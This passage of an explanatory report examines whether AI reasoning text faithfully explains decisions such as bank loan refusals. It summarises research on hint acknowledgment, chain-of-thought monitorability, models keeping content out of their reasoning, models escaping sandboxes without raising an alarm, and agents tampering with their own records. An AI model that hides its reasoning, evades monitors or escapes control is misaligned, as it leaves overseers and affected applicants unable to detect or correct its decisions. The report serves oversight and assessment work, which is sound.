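Some of the cases counted as influenced by the hint may also be coincidences. If a model changes its answer for an unrelated reason and picks at random among the other three options, it has a one in three chance of choosing the hinted one. Its reasoning would then be right to leave out the hint, but the test would count this as a failure. Young reduced this problem by turning off the random choice of words, though hosted models can still vary a little between runs.

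The rate of acknowledgment also varies with the kind of hint. It was 79% for the stolen answer key but only 36% for the model's supposed earlier answer. Young cites another experiment, on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 95% of harmful hints and less than 2% of helpful ones. No single rate therefore describes a model, and results for hints involving professors and answer keys may not apply to factors such as income and address.

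The most basic limit of these tests is that they check only whether the stated reasoning mentions an influence the researchers planted. A high rate of mention shows that the reasoning often includes that influence, but not that it includes the others or gives each its proper weight. A low rate is more conclusive, because it shows that the reasoning regularly omits something that changed the answer.

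A bank could adapt the test to its own decisions, for example by submitting 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's postcode. If the recommendation differed in 50 pairs and the reasoning mentioned the postcode in 15 of those, the disclosure rate for postcodes would be 30%. The bank would also learn that postcodes affect its lending, which is probably more urgent.

### Evidence for a monitor and reasons for a customer

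Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning text is worth doing alongside other methods of catching misbehaviour, even though it will miss some. Their co-authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI.

The argument is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out intermediate steps. For example, a model reconciling sixty bank transactions may need running totals to reach the right result. If so, the totals have to appear somewhere in the text, and a plan to falsify the accounts would probably have to appear as well. Following a hint requires no intermediate steps, so a model can leave the hint out of its reasoning text and still give the same answer. On this view, the hint experiments test reasoning text where it is least likely to be informative.

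*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. The paper rated the leading models of the time as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

But a monitor needs less from the stated reasoning than a customer does. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. One clue may be enough to reveal a problem. Suppose a bank's model wrongly decides 100 of 10,000 applications based on postcode, and its reasoning mentions the postcode in 30 of them. A monitor that reads every file would find 30 suspicious cases, more than enough to justify an investigation. The other 70 applicants would receive an explanation that omits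 the real reason, and they wouldn't benefit from the monitor's findings until the bank corrected the model and reviewed its old decisions.

### What changed in 2026

In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures.

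AISI first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got beyond about six minutes. This matters for Korbak and colleagues' argument because it means fewer tasks require a model to write down its reasoning. A model may already not need to do so for a loan decision that takes a clerk 20 minutes, although mathematics problems are only a rough guide to lending.

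AISI researchers also told models to keep certain content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty over tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI described models' poor performance on such tests as good news for monitoring. AISI's result covers only models explicitly told to leave content out, so it does not show how often reasoning omits things in ordinary use.

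A further test used simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can do. Researchers told models to get out, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Undetected escapes therefore made up about

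0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all runs. AISI tested a version from before release, with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result is a reason to keep reasoning text readable, since a monitor without it can miss a good deal.

According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. In incidents where OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records, their reasoning remained transparent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

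OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at causes. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied two stand-ins for monitorability: what a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. They found that the first improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

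perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. A perfect predictor would score 1.

Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction makes models more capable overall. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve its unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, even if nobody intends this.

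Loss of monitorability may be avoidable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the model's output. The method largely restored monitorability in models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. On three benchmarks, it also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not been damaged in this way. It doesn't reward a model for satisfying any particular monitor, which avoids one obvious way for such training to backfire. It is not yet known whether the method would offset the effect of much lower perplexity in the largest models.

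Developers could at least publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can do without written reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to do this, as OpenAI has. The measure would suit a risk framework well because it can be compared from one release to the next and reveals little about how a company built its model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, goes further and argues that progress in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

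### Looking inside the network

If a model's stated reasoning is unreliable, people could examine the calculations that produced its answer. A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, that each combine their inputs into a single number, called an activation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent.

Some neurons respond mainly to one concept, but many respond to several unrelated ones, which makes them hard to interpret. Even if most neurons had a single clear meaning, a list of those meanings would not be an explanation that a loan applicant could use.

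Suppose that 90% of a network's neurons had one main job, and that a refusal depended on just 20 neurons, chosen at random. The chance that all 20 would have one main job is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

A real answer is likely to depend on far more than 20 neurons. Even if every neuron had a clear label, knowing that one responds to addresses would not show whether the address decided the case. To find out, someone would have to alter the model's internal activity and rerun the application, then explain the results in a sentence the applicant could understand and dispute.

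Examining a model's internals is more promising for narrower questions. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect whether the model is relying on a hint. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors for models that reason in words with monitors for models that replace the words with lists of numbers. The monitors' performance depended more on the task and on how much access they had to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

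A bank can build probes for a model whose weights it holds, but for a closed model it depends on the developer to build them. A probe also picks up only what it was trained to detect. One trained to detect reliance on postcodes would be useful to a compliance officer, but it would not show whether the applicant's missed payments affected the decision.

### What the answer "explanations are available" establishes

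This answer on a checklist shows only that users can get some text about an output. An assessor cannot infer that the text is the model's own reasoning, that it is complete, or that it names the factor that determined the output. A provider could give the same answer whether users see a raw chain of thought, a summary that leaves out the stolen answer key, or a paragraph that the model invents when asked.

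A framework could make the question more useful by asking the provider:

- which text users receive, and whether deployers and regulators can get the raw reasoning in confidence;
- how long the provider keeps that reasoning, so that someone can consult it in a dispute;
- how often the text disclosed facts that testers had changed, on which tasks and under which scoring rule; and
- whether the provider repeated those tests on the current version of the model.

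If the provider can answer only the first question, the assessor should treat the text as a lead to follow up. If the provider also has good test results on tasks like the deployer's, the text deserves more weight, though mainly for the kinds of fact the tests covered.

The bank still has to check any reason it puts in a refusal letter. If the model's text gives two missed payments as the reason, the bank can set the number of missed payments to zero and run the application again several times. If the model still recommends a refusal, the bank can change other facts as well.
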